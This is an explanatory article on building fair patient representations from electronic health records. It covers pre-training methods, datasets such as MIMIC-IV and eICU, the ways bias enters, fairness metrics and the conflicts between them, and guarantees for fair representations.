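# Fair patient representations from electronic health records: pre-training deep models to reduce demographic bias

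## Patient records, learned representations and how bias enters them

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's diagnoses, tests, treatments, notes and visits. A patient representation, or embedding, is a vector of numbers, often a few hundred long, that a model computes from this record. Representations are attractive because the same vector can be the input to one model that predicts death within 30 days and another that predicts readmission, without anyone having to select variables by hand for each. The network that computes the vector is first pre-trained, meaning it is trained on records without labels for any particular prediction. The later predictions are called downstream tasks.

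Reusing the vector can also spread its faults, because if it captures less about some demographic groups than others, every prediction made from it can inherit the difference. Researchers disagree about where to fix this. Some change pre-training to serve groups more evenly, while others expect that pre-training on enough varied records will narrow the gaps without special measures. Others think the problem lies in the data, the outcome labels and hospitals' decisions, and that a better vector would fix little of it.

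### What a record holds

MIMIC-IV, a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, is a useful example of electronic health records. It contains laboratory values, medication orders, bedside measurements from intensive care, radiology reports and discharge summaries (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, 2023). Most entries carry a time. To protect privacy, the database shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which preserves the intervals between events. Diagnoses are recorded as codes from the International Classification of Diseases. Trained coders read the signed notes and assign up to 39 of these codes per hospital stay for billing. The record is therefore a by-product of care and payment rather than a sample designed to represent people's health.

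The older way to turn patient records into model input is to build a table with one row per patient. Sivarajkumar, Huang and Wang (2023), in *Fair Patient Model*, built one from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. They rescaled continuous measurements, turned categories into columns of zeros and ones, and reduced the clinical notes to the weights of 100 topics, which are clusters of words that tend to occur together. The result had 16,965 columns. They dropped columns with too few values and filled the remaining gaps with the column's median, which gives an untested patient the result of a typical patient.

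Most current models instead read a sequence of events in time order, with each event represented by a token, a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. Numbers must first be converted into tokens. For example, Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, sort each measurement into one of ten bins and use separate tokens for elapsed time.

### The denoising autoencoder, step by step

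An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter vector and then rebuilds the input from that vector. A denoising autoencoder starts from a damaged copy of the input. Let $x$ be one patient's row in the table, with $d$ entries. The procedure below uses the notation of Sivarajkumar and colleagues.

1. Corrupt the input. Multiply $x$ entry by entry with a random mask $m$ of zeros and ones, giving $\tilde{x} = x \odot m$. Every entry that meets a zero disappears.
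2. Encode. Compute a shorter vector $h = f(\tilde{x}W + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are adjustable weights and $f$ is a fixed non-linear function.
3. Decode. Compute a reconstruction $x' = g(hW' + b')$ with a second set of weights.
4. Measure the squared error against the original record, before the damage, and average it over all $N$ patients: $L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{d}\lVert x_i - x'_i\rVert^2$.
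5. Adjust the weights a little in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeat.

Suppose a record has a 1 for diabetes and a 1 for metformin, a diabetes drug, and the mask erases the diabetes entry. A reconstruction of 0.1 in that place adds $(1-0.1)^2 = 0.81$ to the patient's sum of squared errors, while a reconstruction of 0.8 adds only 0.04. To get from the first to the second, the weights must capture that metformin and diabetes go together. Since $h$ is far shorter than $x$, the network cannot copy everything through. After training, the decoder is no longer needed. The researchers run each undamaged record through the encoder and keep the middle layer, $h$, as the patient representation. In a stacked autoencoder, they then use $h$ as the input to a second autoencoder, and repeat this for each further level.

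In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) applied this method to hospital records on a large scale. They described about 700,000 patients from the Mount Sinai health system in New York by 41,072 features each, mostly counts of how often a diagnosis, drug, procedure or laboratory test appeared. About 1% of the entries were non-zero. Three stacked layers reduced each patient to 500 numbers. Unlike in the steps above, the decoder reused the encoder's weight matrix instead of learning a second one, and the loss was cross-entropy instead of squared error, a common choice when all inputs lie between zero and one. To test the vectors, they trained a separate classifier for each of 78 diseases and used it to predict which of 76,214 other patients would receive that diagnosis within a year. The average AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, was 0.773,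 compared with 0.659 for the raw features and 0.696 for principal component analysis, a simpler way of compressing a table.

Deep Patient counted laboratory tests but ignored their results. Miotto and colleagues think this partly explains why AUROC stayed below 0.600 for uncomplicated diabetes and high blood pressure, whatever the representation. Doctors look for both conditions in routine check-ups, and if nearly everyone gets a test, having had it means little. Deep Patient's features also left out the order of events. Four years later, *Deep representation learning of electronic health records to unlock patient stratification* (Landi, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2020), from the same health system, described a model trained on the time-ordered records of 1.6 million patients. When the team grouped patients by their vectors, the groups matched actual diseases better than those from Deep Patient,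 with a purity score of 0.31 against 0.24.

### Pre-training objectives in current models

EHR foundation models are large models that developers pre-train on many patients' records for use in a range of later tasks. Most are transformers, networks that compute each event's vector using the other events in the sequence. EHR foundation models differ mainly in what they learn to predict.

Masked-code prediction applies the fill-in-the-blank idea to sequences. Researchers hide some of the codes and train the network to predict them from the rest. Li, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *BEHRT*, feed in each diagnosis with its disease code, the patient's age, its position in the sequence and the visit it belongs to.

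Next-event prediction instead trains a model to predict each event in a record from the events before it. With events $c_1, c_2, \dots$ in order, the loss is $-\sum_i \log P(c_{i+1} \mid c_1, \dots, c_i)$, which *EHRAdapt* (2026) uses to adapt an existing language model to health records. An event adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. The largest published example is Comet, from the software company Epic and its partners. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained it on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. Comet predicts risk without a separate classifier by generating many possible futures for a patient. The predicted risk of stroke, for example, is the share of those futures that contain a stroke. Comet matched or beat task-specific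 models on most of 78 tasks, but it did worse on diagnoses in patients being treated for high cholesterol.

Epic now calls the model Curiosity. Twenty healthcare organisations are validating it, and Epic plans to release it inside its record software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

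Time-to-event prediction estimates when a code will next appear. *MOTOR* (Steinberg, Fries and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to do this for 8,192 codes at once. The network divides the future into periods and estimates a hazard $\lambda$ for each, which is the rate at which the event occurs. Training maximises $\lambda^{\delta}e^{-\lambda U}$, where $U$ is the time observed within the period and $\delta$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This formula can use records that end early, since a patient who left after eight months without a heart attack still contributes eight months of evidence. In the paper's tests, this objective beat next-event pre-training by 2.0%.

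Models now also use more kinds of patient data. *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes Apollo, which combines codes with notes and images for 7.2 million patients of one US hospital system. Its developers tested the resulting vectors on 322 tasks.

*Benchmarking of pre-training strategies for electronic health record foundation models* (Mataraso, D'Souza and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different strategies predicted outcomes for 5,525 patients who had received doxorubicin, a cancer drug that can damage the heart. Pre-training without labels, on the records of 405,679 other patients with 15% of tokens hidden, gave an AUROC of 0.65 for major cardiac events, barely above the 0.64 without pre-training. Pre-training directly on cardiac events gave 0.70. For death, however, the model pre-trained on cardiac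 events scored 0.78, below the 0.79 without pre-training, and the model pre-trained without labels did best at 0.81. Two outcomes at one medical centre are limited evidence, but they fit the usual argument that pre-training without labels suits people who do not yet know what they will want to predict.

### Two ways of reusing a model

A linear probe leaves the pre-trained network frozen and trains only a simple classifier on its vectors. For a yes-or-no outcome, the classifier computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + c)$, where $h$ is the network's vector, $w$ and $c$ are fitted, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. If the vector has 500 numbers, the probe fits 501 values, 500 in $w$ plus $c$. Fine-tuning also adjusts the network's weights on the new task, which takes more computation and can give higher accuracy.

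The choice between a linear probe and fine-tuning matters for fairness. A linear probe comes closest to testing the representation itself, because no probe can recover details that matter for a small group if the frozen vector has lost them. Fine-tuning may recover some of those details, but it may also undo a correction made during pre-training. Mataraso and colleagues showed how much fine-tuning can change a model. They ranked the input features by attention, a rough measure of how heavily the network relies on each, and none of the masked-code model's top 50 features before fine-tuning were in the top 50 afterwards.

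### The data sets that recur

Much of the research uses a few collections. MIMIC-III covers more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019 at the same hospital, and the release that Johnson and colleagues describe has 180,733 patients with a hospital admission, of whom 50,920 spent time in intensive care. The database has since grown to about 365,000 people, according to *M3*, a paper on querying it with language models. Because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV share a hospital and some years, testing a model trained on one with data from the other gives only weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

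The eICU database offers a better test because it holds data on 139,367 intensive-care patients from 208 hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015, not including the Boston hospital (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database*, 2018). The team removed the free-text notes to protect privacy. Researchers also often use records from Columbia University's medical centre in New York, which extend beyond intensive care.

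Reliance on small data sets has drawn criticism. *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models*, a 2023 review of 84 models, found that most were trained on narrow clinical data sets such as MIMIC-III or on public biomedical text.

### How bias enters

The simplest way bias enters is through unequal group sizes. Pre-training minimises an average over patients, so a group with few patients has little effect on the result. Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, accounts for only 7.6% of the intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV. Suppose one group has 900 patients and another has 100, and a change to the model's weights lowers the reconstruction error by 0.01 for the large group but raises it by 0.05 for the small one. The overall average changes by $0.9 \times (-0.01) + 0.1 \times 0.05 = -0.004$. Because the loss falls, training moves the weights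 in that direction. If both groups are given equal total weight in the average, the same change raises the loss by 0.02, and training moves the weights the other way. This method, called reweighting, addresses the cause of the bias in this case, but it adds no new patient histories to the small group.

Sequence models have a related imbalance that comes from record length, not group size. They are usually trained on pieces of one long stream that joins all the records, so each patient counts in proportion to the length of their record. Placidi and colleagues make this weighting adjustable with a parameter $\alpha$, so that a patient $i$ with $M_i$ events to predict gets a share $M_i^{\alpha} / \sum_j M_j^{\alpha}$ of the training. For two patients with 100 and 10,000 events, $\alpha = 1$ gives the first about 1% of the training and $\alpha = 0$ gives each of them half. Their best method for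 controlling these shares raised AUROC by 2.0% on average in four further settings, including a Korean hospital, compared with joined records that had the same barrier between patients. A long record can mean severe illness, but it can also mean good insurance and a clinic nearby, so this rebalancing could plausibly help people who rarely see doctors. However, the gains are averages over all patients and could occur without narrowing the gaps between groups.

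Unequal access and testing are harder to fix. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, argues, without measuring it, that gaps in a record have a structure: a test is absent because a clinician thought it unnecessary, and a diagnosis may be there only because billing required it. Deep Patient shows how this would affect a model. If two people have equally high blood sugar, but one is tested twice a year and the other never, Deep Patient's input has a count of tests for the first and a zero for the second, with no blood sugar results for either. Miotto and colleagues present the masking step as a simulation of unrecorded diagnoses and drugs, but it does not solve this problem because it masks entries at random, while real gaps are more common among people who get less care. Deep Patient's training set also left out everyone with fewer than five records,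 which makes the problem worse. More balanced training can do little here, because giving a sparse record more weight adds no information to it, and people who never came to the hospital have no record to weight.

Demographic information can be missing or wrong. If a registration clerk guesses a patient's race incorrectly, a reweighting scheme gives that patient another group's weight, and any comparison between groups counts the patient in the wrong group. Categories can also be too coarse. Johnson and colleagues report insurance in MIMIC-IV as Medicaid, Medicare or "other", and "other" covers 53.2% of hospital stays, which puts people with good private insurance in the same class as people with none. Balanced training cannot correct these problems because it relies on the same labels.

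The last way bias enters is through an outcome that measures the care people received instead of the care they needed. MOTOR learns to predict the time until someone next assigns a code. If two people fall ill on the same day, and one is diagnosed after a month and the other after two years, the model treats the second as having stayed healthy for longer. Where such delays are more common in one group, the model will learn to predict lower early risk for that group. An algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a similar fault because it used health costs as a measure of illness. Reweighting does not help, because it only improves the model's predictions of the care people received.

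Even data on whether a patient died depend on administrative records. To find deaths outside the hospital, Johnson and colleagues matched MIMIC-IV patients to the Massachusetts death registry by name, date of birth and social security number. An exact match on last name, birth date and social security number produced 77.5% of the links. Patients with neither a registry match nor a death in the hospital's records are counted as alive for a year after their last discharge. The matching is probably more likely to miss the death of a patient who has no social security number or whose name is spelled differently across records.

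## How fairness between patient groups is measured

Researchers measure the fairness of a patient representation by training a classifier on it for a downstream task and comparing the predictions between groups, because they cannot judge fairness by inspecting the vector. The result depends heavily on which comparison they choose. In *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022) reviewed 12 studies and found that nine used only one fairness metric. Five looked at missed or caught cases, four at accuracy and two at the ratio of positive predictions.

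Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will die within 30 days. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and the death rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the patients who die (the true-positive rate) and 10% of those who survive (the false-positive rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 | 80 |
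| Patients who survive | 800 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 90 |
| All flagged patients | 240 (24%) | 170 (17%) |
| Share of flagged patients who die | 67% | 47% |

### Comparing flags and errors

Let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the model flags a patient, $Y=1$ that the patient dies, and $G$ the patient's group. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

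$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

The example fails this test because 24% of group A and 17% of group B are flagged. The formula does not contain $Y$, so it detects unequal access to whatever a flag provides, regardless of who needs it. If each flag leads to a nurse visit, a smaller share of group B gets one.

Equal opportunity compares only the patients who die:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

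The example meets this criterion because both sides are 0.8. A gap would mean the model misses dying patients more often in one group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* with loans in mind, where $Y=1$ is a good outcome such as repaying the debt. In medicine, $Y=1$ is usually a bad outcome, and the opportunity is the care a patient receives after being flagged. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) recommends the criterion for healthcare, provided the outcome labels are reasonably accurate.

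Equalized odds, from the same paper by Hardt and colleagues, adds the matching condition for survivors:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

The example passes this too, because the false-positive rate is 0.1 in both groups. Equalized odds therefore also covers the harm of false alarms.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what clinicians do next. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, compare several clinical uses of predictive models. For readmission, they prioritize the rate of missed cases, because a missed patient goes home without extra support, while a false alarm mostly uses up nurses' time. They do the same for sepsis, but at a fixed alarm rate, because staff who get too many false alarms begin to ignore real ones. When a model predicts death, a false alarm can harm the patient directly, for example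 by prompting a premature conversation with the family about the goals of treatment, so a higher false-positive rate in one group is a serious fault in itself.

### Comparing risks and rankings

Models usually produce a risk score $R$ between 0 and 1, and the flag comes from applying a cut-off. Calibration within groups requires the score to match the observed rate in each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, G=g) = r \quad \text{for every score } r \text{ and group } g$$

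*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) focuses on this criterion for clinical risk models. Suppose the model in the example shows the same risk for everyone it flags. Of the 410 flagged patients, 240 die, so the model shows a risk of 59%, which is too low for group A (67%) and too high for group B (47%). Doctors who trust this figure will tend to undertreat group A and overtreat group B. To calibrate the model, the hospital could show a risk of 67% for flagged patients in A and 47% for those in B. For unflagged patients, it could show 5.3% in A (40 deaths among 760) and 2.4% in B (20 among 830).

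An AUROC gap compares how well the score ranks patients within each group. If $R_1^g$ is the score of a random patient in group $g$ who dies and $R_0^g$ is the score of a random survivor in the same group, the group's AUROC is $P(R_1^g > R_0^g)$, with ties counting as half. A low value means the score does little to separate the group's patients who will die from those who will not. In the example, AUROC is 0.85 in both groups, and calibrating the scores does not change it.

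But a hospital that is short of intensive-care beds has to rank both groups in one list. For this purpose Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed the cross-group measure xAUC:

$$\text{xAUC}(A,B) = P(R_1^A > R_0^B)$$

$\text{xAUC}(A,B)$ is the probability that a patient who dies in group A ranks above a survivor in group B. The fairness measure is the difference between this and $\text{xAUC}(B,A)$. With the four calibrated risks above, $\text{xAUC}(A,B)$ is 0.98 and $\text{xAUC}(B,A)$ is only 0.72. Flagged survivors in group A rank above everyone in group B, and even unflagged survivors in A rank above the patients in B whose deaths the model missed. If patients were seen in order of risk, those in B who are going to die would often wait behind those in A who are not, even though the AUROC gap is zero.

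Kallus and Zhou found a milder form of the same pattern in the Framingham heart study. A logistic regression predicting coronary heart disease within ten years had an AUROC of 0.768 for both sexes. It ranked men who developed the disease above women who did not 79.5% of the time, but ranked women who developed it above men who did not only 73.7% of the time. The standard errors were 1.3 and 2.0 percentage points, so the gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) handles more than two groups by comparing each group's cases with the non-cases of all the other groups together.

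An xAUC gap can occur even when the scores are correct. All four risks in the example are correct, and the gap comes entirely from the different death rates. The gap is unfair only if a random survivor in each group should face the same chance of being ranked too high, which Kallus and Zhou acknowledge is an assumption.

### Why the criteria conflict

The example meets equalized odds but fails demographic parity, and a flag means a 67% chance of death in one group and 47% in the other. A better model would not equalise the flag rates, since even a perfect one would flag more patients in group A. And as long as the error rates are equal, a flag can mean the same in both groups only if the model makes no false alarms. If a group's death rate is $p$, the share that the model flags is

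$$\text{TPR} \times p + \text{FPR} \times (1-p)$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. This gives $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ for A and $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.17$ for B. As long as the model does better than chance, equal error rates mean more flags in the group with more deaths. They also mean that more of its flags are correct, because there are more deaths to find and fewer survivors to flag by mistake.

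Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put this relationship in a single equation while studying scores that courts use to predict reoffending. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged patients who die, and FNR the share of deaths that the model misses. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

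If two groups have the same PPV but different $p$, they cannot also have the same false-positive and false-negative rates unless the model makes no false alarms. Suppose the hospital wants a PPV of 67% in group B as well, while still flagging 80% of the patients who die. The equation then gives B a false-positive rate of 4.4%, less than half the 10% in A. B's false-positive rate cannot stay at 10%, because a PPV of 67% would then require 180 correct flags alongside the 90 false alarms, and only 100 patients in B die.

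Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups
- the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome
- the same average score in both groups for people who do not

All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people with the outcome. The proof is short. Let $x$ be the average score of survivors and $y$ that of patients who die, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of deaths in each group. For the example this gives

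$$800x + 200y = 200 \quad \text{and} \quad 900x + 100y = 100$$

or $y = 1 - 4x$ and $y = 1 - 9x$. Both hold only at $x=0$ and $y=1$, where every survivor scores 0 and every patient who dies scores 1. The four calibrated risks fall well short of that: patients who die have an average score of 54% in A and 38% in B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risks, including a doctor's judgement, so no change to pre-training can avoid it. Developers can still reduce errors in every group, but where base rates differ they have to choose which condition to give up.

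### Differences, ratios and cut-offs

The same gap can look large or small depending on whether researchers report it as a ratio or a difference. Suppose a model flags 2 patients per 1,000 in one group and 10 per 1,000 in another. The ratio is 0.2, far below the 0.8 threshold for suspecting discrimination under a US legal rule of thumb, but the difference is only 0.8 percentage points. If a flag is the only route to a scarce treatment, the fivefold gap in access is probably what matters, whereas the difference is more useful for estimating how many people are affected. The ratio also depends on which outcome researchers count. In this example, 998 and 990 patients per 1,000 are not flagged, a ratio of 0.99.

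Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure fairness with ratios in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*. For demographic parity, they divide the lowest group flag rate by the highest. For equalized odds, they take the smaller of the true-positive and false-positive rate ratios, whereas Roy and colleagues take the larger of the differences in those two rates. The studies are hard to compare because converting between ratios and differences requires the underlying rates.

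The choice of cut-off can matter even more. With the calibrated risks from the example, a cut-off of 40% flags 240 patients in A and 170 in B, and equalized odds holds exactly. Raising the cut-off to 50% still flags 240 patients in A but none in B, so the model catches 80% of deaths in A and none in B. The AUROC gap is zero at both cut-offs. Real scores take many more values, so the change would normally be less abrupt, but a result at one cut-off is weak evidence about another. Equalized odds holds at every cut-off only if, among patients with the same outcome, the scores have the same distribution in each group. Pfohl and colleagues measure how far these distributions differ, which avoids choosing a cut-off, but a hospital still needs to know the error rates at the cut-off it will use.

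### Small groups and missing confidence intervals

Fairness metrics often depend on far fewer patients than the size of a data set suggests. Roy and colleagues point out that the effective sample for a true-positive rate is the number of actual cases. In group B, the rate of 80% comes from 100 deaths, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. If the group had only five deaths and the model caught four, the rate would still be 80%, but the interval would be 38% to 96%. In a real example, *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) reports a true-positive rate of 0.400, based on five deaths, for a subgroup in MIMIC-IV.

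Statistical tests can miss real gaps when subgroups are small. In the simulations of *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test confirmed the same built-in gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a subgroup without a confirmed gap as unresolved, since calling it fair would reward developers for having little data on it.

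Small samples can also create apparent gaps where there are none. If a model's true catch rate is exactly 80% in each of five groups with 20 deaths each, chance alone would put the best and worst observed rates about 20 points apart on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries, such as the largest gap between any two groups, exaggerate true differences, most of all when some groups are small. The usual bootstrap, which recalculates a metric on random resamples of the data, does not solve this because each resample adds further noise. When they applied a corrected estimate to a data set on incomes, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

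*meval* (2025) describes software that reports a confidence interval for every group metric. It uses the Wilson method for rates and, for AUROC in small groups, a bootstrap that resamples cases and non-cases separately so that every resample contains both. However, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small groups. Many studies still omit intervals for fairness metrics. For example, Yu and colleagues give 95% intervals for AUROC and accuracy but describe none for their fairness ratios, so it is hard to judge the reliability of their finding that extra data types added no bias.

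### The dispute over demographic parity in medicine

Demographic parity is the most contested of these criteria in medicine because disease rates often differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues make the main objection, that it then rules out even a perfect model. In the example, a perfect model would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B. To equalise those shares, the hospital would have to miss patients in A who will die, flag patients in B who will not, or both. A model can also meet the criterion by selecting patients accurately in one group and at random in the other, as long as it flags the same share of each.

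Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured this cost in simulations. They studied a common form of reweighting that uses both group and outcome. Each patient gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(G)\,P(Y)}{P(G,Y)}$$

which is the share of such patients one would expect if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share. In the example, each death in A gets a weight of 0.75 and each death in B a weight of 1.5. The classifier then trains as if 15% of both groups died. (Weighting by group size alone would change nothing here, since the groups are equally large.) In a correctly specified logistic regression that includes group membership, a patient in A with a true risk of 50% would now get a prediction of about 41%, and a patient in B with the same true risk about 61%.

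Across 3,000 simulated data sets, the method made a logistic regression's flag rates and rates of missed cases more similar between groups. But when the group with more disease was a minority, with a disease rate of 13.5% against 10% in the majority, the share of its cases that were missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. About three-quarters of the narrowing of the gap came from this group doing worse. The overall disease rate is closer to the larger group's, so the minority's predictions have to move further. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so reporting only accuracy and the size of the gap would have made the method look successful.

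The best argument for demographic parity is that recorded disease rates may be wrong. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration all use the recorded outcome, so errors in the records affect them. Suppose the example concerned depression instead of death, and that 20% of both groups had it, but doctors diagnosed only half the cases in group B. The records would show the same 20% and 10% as before, and the model would still appear to satisfy equalized odds. If it flags undiagnosed patients no more often than healthy ones, it flags 80 of the 100 diagnosed cases in B and 10 of the 100 undiagnosed ones. Its real true-positive rate is then 45% in B, against 80% in A. Of the three comparisons, only the difference in flag rates shows a problem.

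Ionescu and colleagues give postpartum depression as a real case where this may happen. Models have predicted higher risk for white women than for women from ethnic minorities, probably because minority women are screened and treated less. If so, raising the predicted risk for minority women could correct an error. Ionescu and colleagues assume accurate labels in their simulations, so they do not test this possibility. Researchers still debate whether the true rates differ.

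The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a recorded difference is real. Fairness metrics cannot settle that, because the depression example and the original one produce the same table. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that criteria based only on predictions, recorded outcomes and group membership cannot distinguish some situations that call for different judgements about fairness. For deaths in hospital, which records capture fairly well, the case against forcing equal flag rates is strong. For a diagnosis that depends on who gets screened, unequal flag rates are a good reason to investigate, but setting them equal assumes that the true rates of the condition are equal. Screening a random sample from each group would test that assumption.

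## The argument for building fairness into the representation

The definition of demographic parity does not use the outcome, so developers can aim for it before anyone has chosen a prediction task. It is therefore the natural target for researchers who want to correct patient representations during pre-training, and their main mathematical guarantee is about demographic parity.

### One correction for many tasks

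Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, divide the task of building fair classifiers between two parties. An impartial party, such as a regulator, converts each person's data into a representation that no longer reveals group membership. Vendors then use only that representation to build classifiers for their own purposes. In a hospital, the impartial party would be the team that pre-trains the model, and the vendors would be the research groups and software companies that use the model's vectors.

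In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) distinguish an indifferent vendor, who cares only about accuracy, from an adversarial one, who wants to discriminate. If the representation limits the gap between groups that even the adversarial vendor could produce, the data owner does not have to supervise either vendor or trust their goodwill. Most clinical model builders are probably closer to the indifferent kind. They may have no demographic data, or too few patients to compare groups reliably.

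The argument gets stronger as more tasks share a representation. Zheng observes that a single pre-trained model now replaces many purpose-built classifiers. Apollo's developers tested their vectors on 322 tasks. Checking each task for gaps by sex, race, age and insurance would take 1,288 comparisons, and each failed check would need a separate correction. Sivarajkumar and colleagues, whose Fair Patient Model applies this reasoning to hospital data, say that earlier clinical work mostly corrected data sets or finished predictions rather than the representation.

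Deleting the sensitive attribute, the characteristic across which researchers judge fairness, is not enough to make a model fair, because a model without a column for sex can still infer it from a pregnancy code or a prostate test.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the most demanding recent version of the argument in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. They hold that whoever produces the representation is responsible for fairness. The producer should be able to promise, with a stated level of confidence, that no classifier built on the representation will have a gap between demographic groups above a chosen limit, even if the classifier's builder tries to make it unfair.

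### The guarantee and its proof

Let $P_A(h)$ be the share of group A whose patient vector is $h$, and $P_B(h)$ the share of group B. To keep the sums simple, suppose that only a finite number of different vectors occur. A classifier that uses nothing but the vector flags everyone whose vector belongs to some set $S$. The gap between the groups' flag rates is then

$$P_A(S) - P_B(S) = \sum_{h \in S} \left(P_A(h) - P_B(h)\right)$$

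If the two distributions are the same, every term is zero and the classifier satisfies demographic parity. This is true of a linear probe and of a deep network, whatever outcome they predict.

If the distributions differ, the largest possible gap comes from flagging every $h$ that is more common in group A and no others. Removing one of these vectors from $S$ would lower the sum, and adding any other vector could not raise it. The sum for this worst case is the total variation distance between the groups:

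$$TV = \sum_{h:\,P_A(h) > P_B(h)} \left(P_A(h) - P_B(h)\right) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_h \left|P_A(h) - P_B(h)\right|$$

The second equality holds because each distribution sums to one, so the positive and negative differences cancel. For the same reason, swapping the groups gives the same number. So no classifier can have a parity gap larger than $TV$.

Suppose there are three possible vectors. In group A, 50% of patients have the first, 30% the second and 20% the third. In group B, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The total variation distance between the two groups is 0.10. A classifier that flags only the third vector selects 20% of A and 10% of B, and one that flags the second and third selects 50% of A and 40% of B. The gap is 10 percentage points in both cases, and no other choice of vectors to flag produces a larger one.

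The same distance describes how well someone could guess a patient's group from the vector. The best strategy here is to guess A for the third vector and B for the other two, which is right for 20% of group A and 90% of group B. The average of these, the balanced accuracy, is 55%. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, write the limit as

$$\text{parity gap} \le 2 \times \text{best balanced accuracy} - 1$$

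which again gives 0.10. Madras and colleagues prove this by noting that any classifier with a parity gap can double as a guesser of group membership. If it flags more of group A, guessing "A" for flagged patients and "B" for everyone else gives a balanced accuracy above 50%, and the best guesser does at least as well.

The guarantee applies only to classifiers that use the vector alone. It no longer holds if a hospital adds the patient's age as another input or sets a different cut-off for each group. It also no longer holds if a team fine-tunes the encoder, because fine-tuning changes the vectors.

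### What equal distributions leave out

Take the earlier example of 30-day deaths, with 1,000 patients in each group and death rates of 20% and 10%. Suppose a corrected representation has only two values, high and low, and 200 patients in each group have the high value. A classifier that flags them could give these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged patients | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
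| Deaths flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Survivors flagged | 40 of 800 (5%) | 110 of 900 (12%) |
| Share of flagged patients who die | 80% | 45% |

Demographic parity holds exactly, but the error rates differ between the groups, and so does the chance that a flagged patient dies. Better training would not fix this, since no useful model can have both equal flag rates and equal error rates when death rates differ. The score also cannot be calibrated in both groups, because a calibrated score would average 20% in group A and 10% in group B, while any score computed from identically distributed vectors has the same average in both.

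Developers can instead match the distributions separately among patients who die and among survivors. Applying the proof within each outcome then limits the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. This requires outcome labels during training, and the limit covers only the labeled outcome, so vectors that match for deaths may not match for readmissions. Luo and colleagues extend their method to equal opportunity and equalized odds in this way, and they also assume that labels for the downstream task are available.

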